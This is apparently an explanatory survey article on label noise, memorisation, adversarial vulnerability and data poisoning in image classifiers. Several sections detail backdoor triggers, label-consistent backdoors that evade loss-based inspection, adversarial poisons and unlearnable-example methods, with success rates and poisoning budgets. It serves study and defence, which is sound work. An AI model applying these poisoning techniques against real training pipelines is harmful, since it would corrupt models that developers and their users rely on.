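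Networks don't always learn the pattern before they memorise the wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, that fitted the wrong labels slightly before the right ones under three different training algorithms. Part of the reason may be that the correct rule in modular arithmetic isn't visible as a simple pattern in the inputs, so the correct labels are no easier to fit early on. That can't fully explain the reversal, because it also appeared on MNIST when every gradient step used the entire training set. Most of the evidence that networks learn patterns first comes from training with small batches, which developers normally use.

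A network can also keep a general rule after it has memorised wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned four-digit addition from data with some wrong answers. They reproduced the wrong answers they had seen and still added correctly on new problems. Even on the memorised problems, the models still carried out the steps of addition, and the memorisation relied on the intermediate results. The models were small and had no earlier training, so larger ones may behave differently.

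### How much random error a network tolerates

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many random labels a network could tolerate in its training data. They kept every correctly labelled image and added α randomly labelled copies of each. On MNIST, a small convolutional network classified 91% of clean test digits correctly at α = 100. A 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 at α = 10. On ImageNet at α = 5, an 18-layer network had the right class among its five best guesses 70% of the time.

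In the MNIST experiment, each digit had 100 random labels in addition to its correct one, which people often misreport slightly as 100 wrong labels for every right one. A random label among ten classes is correct one time in ten, so about 11 of the 101 labels are right, and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 10. The right label is in a small minority but is still the most common. Within a batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from the small surplus of right labels add up.

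The set-up also makes memorising difficult. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, so one picture of a 4 appeared 101 times with conflicting labels, and no classifier can fit them all. They got essentially the same results when they drew the mislabelled digits from images that had not appeared with a clean label. But that test used 2,500 clean images, and MNIST has only 60,000 training digits, so it can't have gone beyond 23 noisy images per clean one.

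The network also needs more clean labels as noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. An informal partial rerun, also called *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), likewise found that accuracy fell as noise increased, but its accuracy was much lower, below 60% for most models at α = 50. Its code seems to select the best model incorrectly, so it is weak evidence against the original figures.

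The experiment that matters most for an attacker is the one in which Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong class more and more common among the errors, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy hardly changed until that class was almost as common as the right one, then dropped. With 100 noisy labels per clean one, two extra labels of the same wrong class per digit would be enough to overtake the right answer. Rolnick and colleagues state that they assume no adversary.

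Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a version of the same condition. If errors are spread evenly over *K* classes and the share of wrong labels stays below (*K* − 1)/*K*, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. For ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common. The MNIST experiment came close to this limit, with about 89% wrong labels. The theorem does not cover errors concentrated on one kind of image, which are the errors a poisoner would choose.

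### Wrong labels that share a trigger

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares flipped labels with a shared trigger on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Flipped labels visibly lowered the models' ordinary accuracy. The trigger worked on 96.67% to 100% of test images and often left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. In logistic regression, the linear method used in the 3-versus-7 classifier, poisoning 5% of the training set made the trigger work on 98.56% of marked MNIST digits and changed ordinary accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. These models are simple and the trigger is artificial, so the difference between the two attacks is probably sharper than it would be if the trigger were sunglasses in a photograph.

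Networks also generally learn triggered examples more easily than normal ones, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that most of the examples with the lowest training loss are poisoned. This is a problem for the many methods of cleaning noisy data that assume examples with a consistently low loss are probably labelled correctly. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this assumption the small-loss hypothesis. It works for scattered errors, because networks fit the correct majority first, but a developer who keeps only the low-loss examples in a poisoned dataset might end up with a higher proportion of poisoned ones.

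The wrong labels have to agree with each other for the network to learn the pattern. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tests attackers who give 10%, 30% or 50% of the triggered images a random label and the rest the label they want the network to predict. With more random labels, the network learned the triggered images more slowly and the attack succeeded less often. In the two-class example, randomising 30% of the marked cats' labels leaves about 85% labelled "dog" and 15% labelled "cat". A marked cat's score then falls from +1 to +0.7, so the attack still works, but by a smaller margin.

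A few correct counterexamples may not help much, though. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) concerns misleading patterns that hold for most of the training set. The network relies on the pattern and memorises the exceptions. This brings the training loss close to zero, so there is almost no error left to drive learning of a better rule. If 10 of the 100 marked cats kept the label "cat", a model with private weights would memorise those 10 and still call a new marked cat a dog.

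Whether a network can learn a trigger depends on its spare capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines the memorisation capacity of a class of models as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs it can memorise on top of the true classifier. Under the paper's assumptions, a backdoor attack can succeed only if this number is above zero for the kinds of mark the attacker can add. The cat-and-dog model without a weight for the mark has no such capacity, so it could not learn a backdoor from any number of marked images.

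Developers can't simply remove a modern network's spare capacity, but they can train the network in ways that make it less likely to use that capacity. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports training settings that give both high accuracy on clean images and resistance to the backdoor trigger.

The worked example shows how this can happen. Adding a penalty of 200(*a*² + *b*²) to the loss with the 100 mislabelled marked cats changes the best fit to *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.66. A marked cat then scores −0.31 and counts as a cat again, and ordinary images keep their correct class. The weight on the class signal stays large because the 9,900 correctly labelled images support it, while only 100 support the weight on the mark. But the penalty would shrink the weight on the mark just as much if the labels were correct and the 100 marked animals were dogs that look like cats.

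### Why networks memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theory of this conflict between ignoring errors and learning rare cases. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of example, most of them rare. The bird class, for instance, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. The rare kinds form the "long tail" of the data, and many of them will appear exactly once in a training set of *n* examples.

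Feldman measures how far a training method *A* memorises the label *y*ᵢ of example *x*ᵢ in a dataset *S* by

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, trained on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, trained on *S* without example *i*],

where *h* is the trained model and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is near 0 if the other examples already imply the label. It is near 1 if the model gets the label right only when that very example is in the training set.

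Memorising the only training example of its kind helps with other images of that kind if the kind makes up about one in *n* of all images, where *n* is the number of training examples, but it gains nothing if the example is a freak that will never recur. These cases can't be distinguished from a single example, so a model has to memorise the useless rare examples to do well on the useful ones. In one calculation, Feldman assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a method that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

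The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common kind, the many correct examples reveal the error, and memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. If the image is the only one of its kind, the learner's best option is to trust the label, provided that labels are more often right than wrong.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing those trained on a given example with those that were not. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of randomly chosen images. The images with scores near 1 were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

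They then looked for pairs in which memorising one training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The strongest pairs were almost all near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which exaggerates the benefit of memorising. Most pairs were weaker, and their images only looked alike.

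A single memorised label can therefore decide the answer for a new image. Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs with matching labels, so they didn't measure how often a *wrong* label spreads this way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the label being true. If a training set contains one crossed seven, training pushes the network just as much to memorise the label if it is 3 as if it is 7, and a new crossed seven may well get the same label.

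A memorisation score would not expose a larger attack either. A model trained without one of the 100 marked cats labelled "dog" would still call that cat a dog because of the other 99, so the cat's score is about 0, like that of a typical, correctly labelled image. The score picks out labels that the rest of the data doesn't support, but the planted images support each other's labels.

Feldman and Zhang's results also show a limit of the linear example, because a deep network doesn't store its exceptions in weights reserved for them. When they retrained only the last layer of a network on fixed internal representations, just 38 CIFAR-100 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the memorising had already happened in the earlier layers, which gave the odd images representations close to those of other images with the same label.

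The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the proofs that memorising is necessary apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, studied a training method designed to withstand wrong labels. It gradually replaces labels to which the network assigns low probability with the network's own predictions, and gives less weight to examples with uncertain predictions. The method resists random label noise well, but it failed to learn the rare classes in data with very uneven class sizes. Chiu and colleagues describe these classes as "in a sense indistinguishable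 from label noise".

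## Can random label errors alone create adversarial examples?

Random label errors can create adversarial examples if a model fits them exactly and the training set is large enough. The model may still do well on ordinary test images, because each wrong label causes errors only in a small area around one training example. But with a large training set, most inputs are close to one of these areas, so an attacker can move them into it with a small change. Nobody has yet proved why datasets of realistic size are already large enough for this to happen.

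### Good accuracy with a mistake near almost every input

Suppose every input is a point on a line from 0 to 1, with cats to the left of the middle and dogs to the right. A training set contains 1,000 random points, 10 of them with the wrong label. A classifier can fit every training example, which researchers call interpolation, by repeating the wrong label at those 10 exact points and answering correctly everywhere else. A new point practically never coincides with one of the 10, so the classifier's test accuracy is 100%.

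Suppose an attacker can move any input by up to 0.05. The attacker can then cause an error on any input within that distance of a mislabelled point. Such inputs make up about two thirds of the total. With 10,000 training points and the same 1% error rate, there are 100 wrong labels, and nearly every input is close enough to one. More data makes this classifier more vulnerable, although its test accuracy stays perfect.

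Adversarial risk measures this vulnerability. For a model *f*, it is

R_adv(*f*, ρ) = Pr[there is a point *z* with ‖*z* − *x*‖ ≤ ρ and *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*\*(*x*)],

where *x* is a random input, *f*\*(*x*) is its true class and ρ is the distance the attacker can move it. With ρ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary test error.

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that wrong labels can force up the adversarial risk of any model that fits them. They suppose that a number of balls of radius ρ together contain a share *c* of all inputs, and that each training label is flipped with probability η. With enough training examples, every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can move any input in a ball to a mislabelled example, where the model gives the wrong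 answer. The adversarial risk at that distance is therefore at least *c*.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that each ball contains a fair share of the data and that all the inputs in a ball belong to the same class. Well-separated, compact classes would satisfy both, but photographs may not. If Feldman is right that most kinds of image in a class are rare, many balls would contain too little data to include a wrong label.

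### What happens in trained networks

Sanyal and colleagues also attacked networks they had trained on wrong labels. They built their simplest dataset from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, which they copied 4,000 times with random noise added to the pixels. They flipped some of the labels and then let an attacker change each pixel of a test image by up to about 0.25.

The results depended on the amount of noise added to the pixels. With little noise, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With moderate noise, the network began to memorise the wrong labels as their number grew. Its test error remained very low, but its adversarial error rose quickly. With even more noise, the network fitted every label and both errors rose, but the adversarial error rose more.

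Sanyal and colleagues found the same thing on the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10 with three common types of network. As they increased the share of random labels, adversarial error rose sharply while test error grew much more slowly.

In the two-digit experiment, the network had learned the two digits after 20 iterations, but not the wrong labels. It had far fewer adversarial examples at that point than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted the wrong labels too. Most of the later adversarial examples had internal representations close to those of mislabelled training images. This suggests that the wrong labels caused them, and it explains why stopping training early can make a network less vulnerable.

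Adversarial training also reduces memorisation. This method alters the training images to fool the network as it learns, and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted the whole dataset. An adversarially trained network's output differed from the given label on 997 training examples, 994 of which were mislabelled, so it must still have fitted most of the random labels.

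Adversarial training also keeps a network from learning rare images with correct labels. The 2020 preprint of the same paper shows pairs of similar, unusual images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one misclassified. A ResNet-50 scored 95.25% on unaltered test images after ordinary training, 92.77% after training against weak attacks and 81.62% after training against stronger ones. Feldman described this conflict between ignoring errors and learning rare cases.

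Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new data well. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On harder datasets, random label errors may lower test accuracy enough for a developer to notice.

### A bound for any distribution of data

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed both of the strong assumptions. Take any region *C* of the space of inputs, and write μ(*C*) for the share of the data inside it. Let *N* be the covering number of *C*, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover it. Each training label is again flipped with probability η. If the number of training examples *m* satisfies

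*m* ≥ (8*N* / (μ(*C*)η)) · log(2*N*/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set exactly has an adversarial risk of at least μ(*C*)/4 at distance ρ.

The proof looks for groups of inputs that are close together, share a class and are common enough to collect a wrong label. For two classes, the argument goes like this:

1. Cut *C* into *N* pieces, each inside one of the balls. Any two points in a piece are then at most ρ apart.
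2. Throw away every piece that holds less than μ(*C*)/(2*N*) of the data. Since there are only *N* pieces, this discards less than half of the data in *C*.
3. In each remaining piece, keep only the inputs of the more common class. This discards at most half of what was left, so the groups that remain hold at least μ(*C*)/4 of all the data.
4. If a training example in one of these groups has a wrong label, the classifier repeats that label at that point. Every other input in the group has the same true class and lies within ρ of the point, so an attacker can make it fail.
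5. A random training example falls in a given group and has a wrong label with probability at least ημ(*C*)/(4*N*). The chance that all *m* examples miss the group is at most e^(−*m*ημ(*C*)/(4*N*)), which is tiny for the *m* in the theorem.

Suppose ten balls cover all the data, so *N* = 10 and μ(*C*) = 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05, and the formula gives 8 × 10/0.1 × log(400), or about 4,800 examples. With this many examples, at least a quarter of all inputs have a misclassified point within ρ. Each group has about 12 wrong labels on average, and the chance that a given group has none is about six in a million, so the constant in the formula is larger than necessary.

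If the ten balls each held a tenth of the data and only one class, the earlier theorem would need only 530 examples to guarantee that every input is vulnerable. Without those assumptions, the new theorem needs about nine times as much data and guarantees a quarter as much damage, but it covers any distribution.

Paleka and Sanyal show that the bound is almost tight if we assume nothing about how the model learns. To see why the bound must depend on *N*, suppose the data form *N* equally common clusters that are far apart, and a classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled points. About η*m* of the training examples are mislabelled, and each makes only the inputs in its own cluster vulnerable. If η*m* is much smaller than *N*, most clusters contain no wrong label, so the inputs in them are safe.

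### Does it help an attacker to choose the errors?

Paleka and Sanyal prove that random label flips do nearly as much harm as the worst possible choice of flips at the same error rate, provided that an attacker can move the inputs twice as far and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

If a flipped label endangers an input at distance ρ, the input lies in the ball of radius ρ around the flipped example. A random flip will probably miss that example but may hit another of the same class in the same ball. The distance doubles because this other example can be up to 2ρ from the input. Random errors also require more data because several may land in one ball before any lands in another, just as someone buying random packets of trading cards gets many duplicates before completing the set.

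This is consistent with the evidence that 100 wrong labels on marked cats do far more damage than 100 scattered ones, because the two comparisons measure different kinds of harm. The theorem covers only the harm that wrong labels force on *every* classifier that fits them, including one that is wrong only at the mislabelled points. It leaves out the rule that a real network learns from the mark. Choosing which labels to change therefore still matters a lot to an attacker who wants unmodified inputs to fail. An attacker willing to alter inputs later could change labels at random, and those errors would be much harder to tell apart from honest mistakes.

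### Human errors do less damage than random ones

Real labelling errors aren't random, so Paleka and Sanyal compared them with random ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators, who mislabelled about 9% of CIFAR-10 and about 40% of CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they also made a version with random errors at the same rate. Networks trained on the human errors were less vulnerable to attack than those trained on the random errors.

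Their explanation is that people mostly mislabel unusual or ambiguous images from the long tail. Few other images lie near these, so a wrong label there makes few inputs vulnerable. Suppose nine common kinds of image each make up 11% of a dataset and one rare kind makes up the other 1%. If all the wrong labels are on the rare kind, they make 1% of inputs vulnerable. The same number of random errors would be spread over all ten kinds and could make every input vulnerable.

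The patterns in human errors may also contribute, because a network can partly learn them without memorising individual images. A network that did so would contain fewer isolated mistakes for an attacker to find, though it might confuse similar classes more often on unmodified photographs. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of rarity.

This is mildly good news for developers, because experiments with random labels probably overstate the harm that ordinary annotation mistakes do. But an attacker who flips labels at random would do more damage than careless annotators who make the same number of errors.

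### The bound needs far too much data

The theorem can't explain the experiments that inspired it. If an attacker can change each pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, covering the space of all such images takes ten steps for each of the 784 pixels, so the covering number is 10^784. The theorem then needs about 10^784 training examples, but networks trained on 50,000 are already vulnerable.

Real digits fill only a tiny part of this space, so a well-chosen region *C* would need fewer balls. That is unlikely to be enough, because the theorem requires a mislabelled training image within the attacker's reach, and in high dimensions images are rarely that close. Even in the two-digit experiment, two noisy copies of the same digit typically differed by more than 0.25 at hundreds of pixels. The attacker couldn't have turned a test image into a mislabelled training image, so the network must have given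 the wrong answer well beyond the mislabelled images themselves.

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that real networks become vulnerable with so little data because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some of the many solutions that fit the data. A classifier that is wrong only at isolated points fits the data perfectly, but ordinary training never finds it. Networks change their output gradually from one input to the next, so fitting one wrong label also changes their answers for other inputs. They show in theory that inductive bias can amplify the harm from wrong labels.

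An artificial example by Sanyal and colleagues shows that robustness to attack can depend heavily on the kind of solution a learner prefers. The inputs lie close to whole numbers on a line, and the true class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. A learner that looks for a rule about binary digits can't fit the wrong labels, so it follows the majority of labels, finds the true rule and makes no errors even under attack. Given the same noisy data, a learner that divides the line into intervals can fit every wrong label and still have a test error of zero, but its adversarial risk is then at least 10%.

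### Later work on the conjecture

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to the proposed mechanism. They study linear models with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and they analyse the one with the smallest overall size, which simple gradient training reaches when the weights start at zero.

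The cat-and-dog model with private weights shows that they can. After it has memorised 100 scattered errors, it still scores a new image −0.98 or +0.98, so its accuracy hasn't changed. But 100 of the private weights now have a size of 1.98, and the other 9,900 have a size of 0.02. Suppose each private weight responds to some small detail that only one training image contains. An attacker can then add a little of every detail at once. The vector of private weights has length √(100 × 1.98² + 9,900 × 0.02²), or about 19.9, so a change of length 0.98/19.9, or about 0.05, brings the score to zero, even though the new image is nowhere near a mislabelled one. Without wrong labels, the attacker would need a change of length 1.

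Hao and Zhang prove a general version for predicting numbers from noisy data. Under conditions in which overfitting is benign, the ordinary error shrinks to zero as the training set grows, while the error under attack grows without limit. In their setting, both the true rule and a model that fits noiseless data exactly are robust, so the harm comes from fitting the noise. Under some further conditions, no strength of penalty on large weights makes both errors small. They obtain parallel results for two-layer networks, but only in a simplified setting where the weights barely change during training.

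Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a limit on how well any method that fits noisy data closely can perform under attack. In their setting, the training outputs equal a smooth function plus random noise, and an attacker can move each new input by up to *r*. Fitting the data exactly adds a term to the best achievable error under attack, and this term depends on the largest noise value among the training points within *r* of the input. Fitting the data loosely, with a tolerance that grows slowly with the size of the dataset, avoids the extra error.

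One simulation used 80 noisy points from a simple curve. Without an attack, the median error was 0.072 for a standard smoothing method and 0.093 for a method that passed exactly through every point. When the attacker could move inputs by 0.05, the smoothing method's error rose to 0.158 and the other's to 0.827, so two methods with similar errors on ordinary test data can differ about fivefold under a small attack.

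Peng and Yang also find what they call a curse of sample size. With more noisy points to pass through, the fitted curve gets spikier, and an attacker of fixed strength can do more harm. They conclude that networks with almost no training error can't reach the best possible robustness. For images, this theorem has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the damage becomes severe only when the number of examples reaches roughly 1/*r*^*d* for inputs with *d* dimensions. With *r* = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that is again 10^784 examples.

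Neither result proves the conjecture, which appears to still be open. Hao and Zhang account for inductive bias, but only in models much simpler than the networks people use. Peng and Yang cover all models, so their result can't show what a particular model's bias adds. A proof would have to explain why an ordinary deep network spreads the effect of a wrong label so far. The dimpled manifold account, which describes decision boundaries that run close to the training images, is one attempt to picture this.

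### Wrong labels are not the only cause

Correcting every label wouldn't make networks robust. MNIST has very few label errors, yet Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone can explain, and suspect that networks also learn poor internal representations. In their 2020 preprint, they trained a network to tell apart the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then added up its outputs to predict the dataset's broader categories. It withstood attacks better than a network trained directly on the broad categories, at every attack strength they tested. The more detailed labels had apparently taught it more useful features.

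*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training a two-layer network by very small gradient steps leads to a network that classifies new data well but fails under small changes to its inputs. This happens even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. The harmful change depends only on the distribution of the data, so the same change works on different inputs and against different trained networks. This vulnerability can arise without any wrong labels, because the training method itself tends to produce networks that rely on patterns an attacker can easily reverse.

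## Can correctly labelled images teach the wrong pattern?

A network can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled images if that pattern is easier to use for predicting the label than the object itself. An attacker can cause this by making the object harder for a network to recognise, using changes that people hardly notice, or by adding a faint pattern so easy to learn that the network relies on it instead of the object.

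### A trigger on images that are hard to classify

Wrong labels can expose a backdoor attack. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 mislabelled images, each containing a trigger, among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and anyone who looked through those 300 would have found several with obviously wrong labels.

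They therefore tried putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the class they wanted the network to predict. This hardly worked. Even when a quarter of the class's training images carried the trigger, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The object in the image already explains the label, which is also why the mark's weight in the cat-and-dog model was *b* = 0.

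To make the network learn the trigger, Turner and colleagues first altered the images to make the object harder to classify, then added the trigger and kept the label. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, changed the pixels to increase a separate network's error as much as possible, as for an adversarial example. They limited both kinds of change so that every image they inspected still matched its label.

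With the second method, 75 altered images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. That is 1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set. Accuracy on normal test images did not noticeably change.

In the cat-and-dog model, suppose the attacker lowers the class signal of 100 marked dogs, all labelled "dog", from +1 to some value *s*′. The model fits every label with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 − *s*′, so a new cat with the mark scores −1 + *b* = −*s*′.

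| Class signal in the 100 marked dogs | *b* | Score of a new cat with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (unaltered) | 0 | −1 (cat) |
| 0 (erased) | 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | +1 (dog) |

People see correctly labelled dogs in the last row, but the model is trained only on the numbers, which are identical to those for 100 marked cats wrongly labelled "dog".

The table also fits a result from Turner and colleagues, who used random noise to make images harder to classify. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot weakened it. They attribute this to heavy noise erasing the object, so that the network needs only a weak link between the trigger and the label. At test time, a clearly visible object overrides that link. An adversarial change, by contrast, adds evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh.

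Training records support this account. The network's loss on the poisoned images was about as low as on normal ones, and often lower. On the same images with the trigger removed, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network had learned to classify the poisoned images mainly by the trigger.

The trigger's position matters, because random cropping and flipping during training made a trigger in a single corner almost useless. The attack also usually needs the trigger at test time. But when *every* training image of a class was altered and carried the trigger, the network misclassified normal test images of that class, because it had relied on the trigger alone to recognise them.

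### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did this for whole datasets without any visible trigger. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then searched for a change to each image that would make the network misclassify it, altering each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. They kept the original labels, which a person would still give, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images.

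A ResNet-18 trained on clean images classified 94.56% of normal test images correctly. One trained on the altered images scored 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Four other types of network scored between 6% and 11%, although the alterations had been made using a ResNet-18. When the alterations were half as large, the ResNet-18 scored 40%.

Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, as it does with adversarial examples at test time.

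On ImageNet, changing the training images to push each one towards any wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. Pushing all images of one class towards the same wrong class lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that, without a set target, the changes push most images towards a few classes, so the added patterns are only weakly related to the label and the network ignores them.

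The new networks learned their altered training images easily. The ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of them but correctly classified only 6.16% of the original versions, so almost any normal photograph was a natural adversarial example for it.

Suppose the attacker alters pictures of dogs until the first network classifies them as cats. The pictures now contain features that the first network uses to recognise cats, but they are still labelled "dog". A new network trained on them learns to associate cat features with the label "dog". Normal photographs of cats also have those features, so the new network classifies them as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the new networks confused the same pairs of classes used to make the poison. This also explains how accuracy can fall below chance, since a network that makes systematic errors can be right less often than one that guesses.

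So for the network, the data are largely mislabelled. The dog's shape agrees with the label, but the features most useful to a network belong to another class. Fowl and colleagues tested this by replacing each label with the class that the first network assigned to the altered image. A dog altered towards "cat" was now labelled "cat", which a person would call wrong. Training on these labels raised accuracy on normal test images from 6.25% to 78.98%. Accuracy was 75.69% when they used the first network's full list of class probabilities as the label.

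Their introduction describes such networks as almost as good as networks trained on clean images, which is too generous for a gap of about 16 points. Some of the recovery may also have come from the labels, because a network's answers reveal something about how it separates the classes, whatever pictures it is answering about. As a check, they trained a network on photographs of house numbers, labelled with the answers of the CIFAR-10 network. It scored 30.19% on normal CIFAR-10 images. That is well above chance, so some information does pass through the labels, but most of the recovery must come from features in the altered pictures. (The relabelling test comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who in 2019 trained networks on wrong labels alone.)

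In another version of the test, the researchers removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled training set. The network could still recognise normal cats because it had learned from pictures of another class that had been altered towards "cat".

The features involved seem to be non-robust, meaning they predict the label on normal data but can be reversed by a change too small for people to notice. When Fowl and colleagues made the poison with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on such features, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images still scored 81.79%.

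### "Unlearnable" data and shortcuts

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) changed images in the opposite direction, using small changes that *lower* a network's loss on the correct label. They expected a network to learn almost nothing from such images because training on them would hardly move the weights. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered this way correctly classified 19.93% of normal test images when each training image had its own change, and 16.42% when all images of a class shared one. The same network scored about 95% after training on clean images.

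*Unlearnable Examples* also reports that adversarial changes made separately for each image do not stop a network from learning, which conflicts with the results of Fowl and colleagues. Some of the difference is probably due to the number of steps used to search for each change, which was 20 in *Unlearnable Examples* and 250 in Fowl and colleagues' work. In a comparison by Fowl and colleagues, a single-step method left accuracy at 76%.

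In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the different methods have in common that could explain why both directions work. They subtracted the original images to isolate the added changes, gave each change the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the changes alone. It fitted 100% of the changes made by Huang and colleagues' method, and at least 91.5% for each of the other methods they tested, including adversarial changes. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of the clean images.

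The changes therefore give the network a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but fails on normal data. Feeders are a natural example, since classifiers associated them with hummingbirds. Yu and colleagues then generated simple patterns without a network and added them to the images. These patterns worked as well as the optimised changes. Generating them for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier methods had needed dozens of hours.

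*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) added a fixed random pattern to every training image, using one pattern per class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 10.12% on normal images, compared with 94.62% after clean training. A network that has learned only the random patterns can't tell the classes apart when the patterns are missing, so its accuracy is near chance. Random patterns contain no cat or dog features, so borrowed features can't fully explain this kind of poisoning, though they do explain the systematic errors that Fowl and colleagues found.

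Some networks learn shortcuts less readily than others. The random patterns failed against a DenseNet-121 in a test with a different limit on the size of the change. Most successful methods add patterns that a linear classifier can separate, but shortcuts don't have to be that simple. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that a linear classifier can fit only 39.58% of the changes added by one effective method.

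### How well the changes protect personal photographs

Huang and colleagues intended their method to protect people whose photographs companies collect from the web to train commercial models. Yu and colleagues mention one company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent. If people altered their pictures with this method before uploading them, the pictures would look normal to friends but be of little use for training.

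The first tests were promising. Huang and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575. The trained network recognised those 50 people in only 16% of their unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. With Fowl and colleagues' adversarial changes, the network recognised the protected people in 8% of their unaltered photographs.

But face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, still worked well for the 50 protected people. Such a system needs only a good general description of faces, which it can learn from everybody else's pictures.

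Protection also depends on how many clean pictures remain. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the whole set scored about 87%, compared with 84.30% for training on the clean 20% alone. The altered images added little, but they didn't stop the network learning from the clean ones. That may be enough for someone who only wants their own pictures to be useless, but it does little for a person whose older, unaltered photographs are already online, since a network can learn the face from those. A newer method seems to damage mixed datasets. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 69.68% when half of the data were altered, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone.

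Most of this research tested networks trained from scratch, but developers now commonly start from a network already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this pretraining undoes much of the protection. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on images altered by the method of Huang and colleagues reached only 16.42% accuracy, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82%. The pretrained network reached 84.10% when trained on clean images and 82.72% when trained on images altered by another older method, so that method barely protected the images. The protection gradually returned as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

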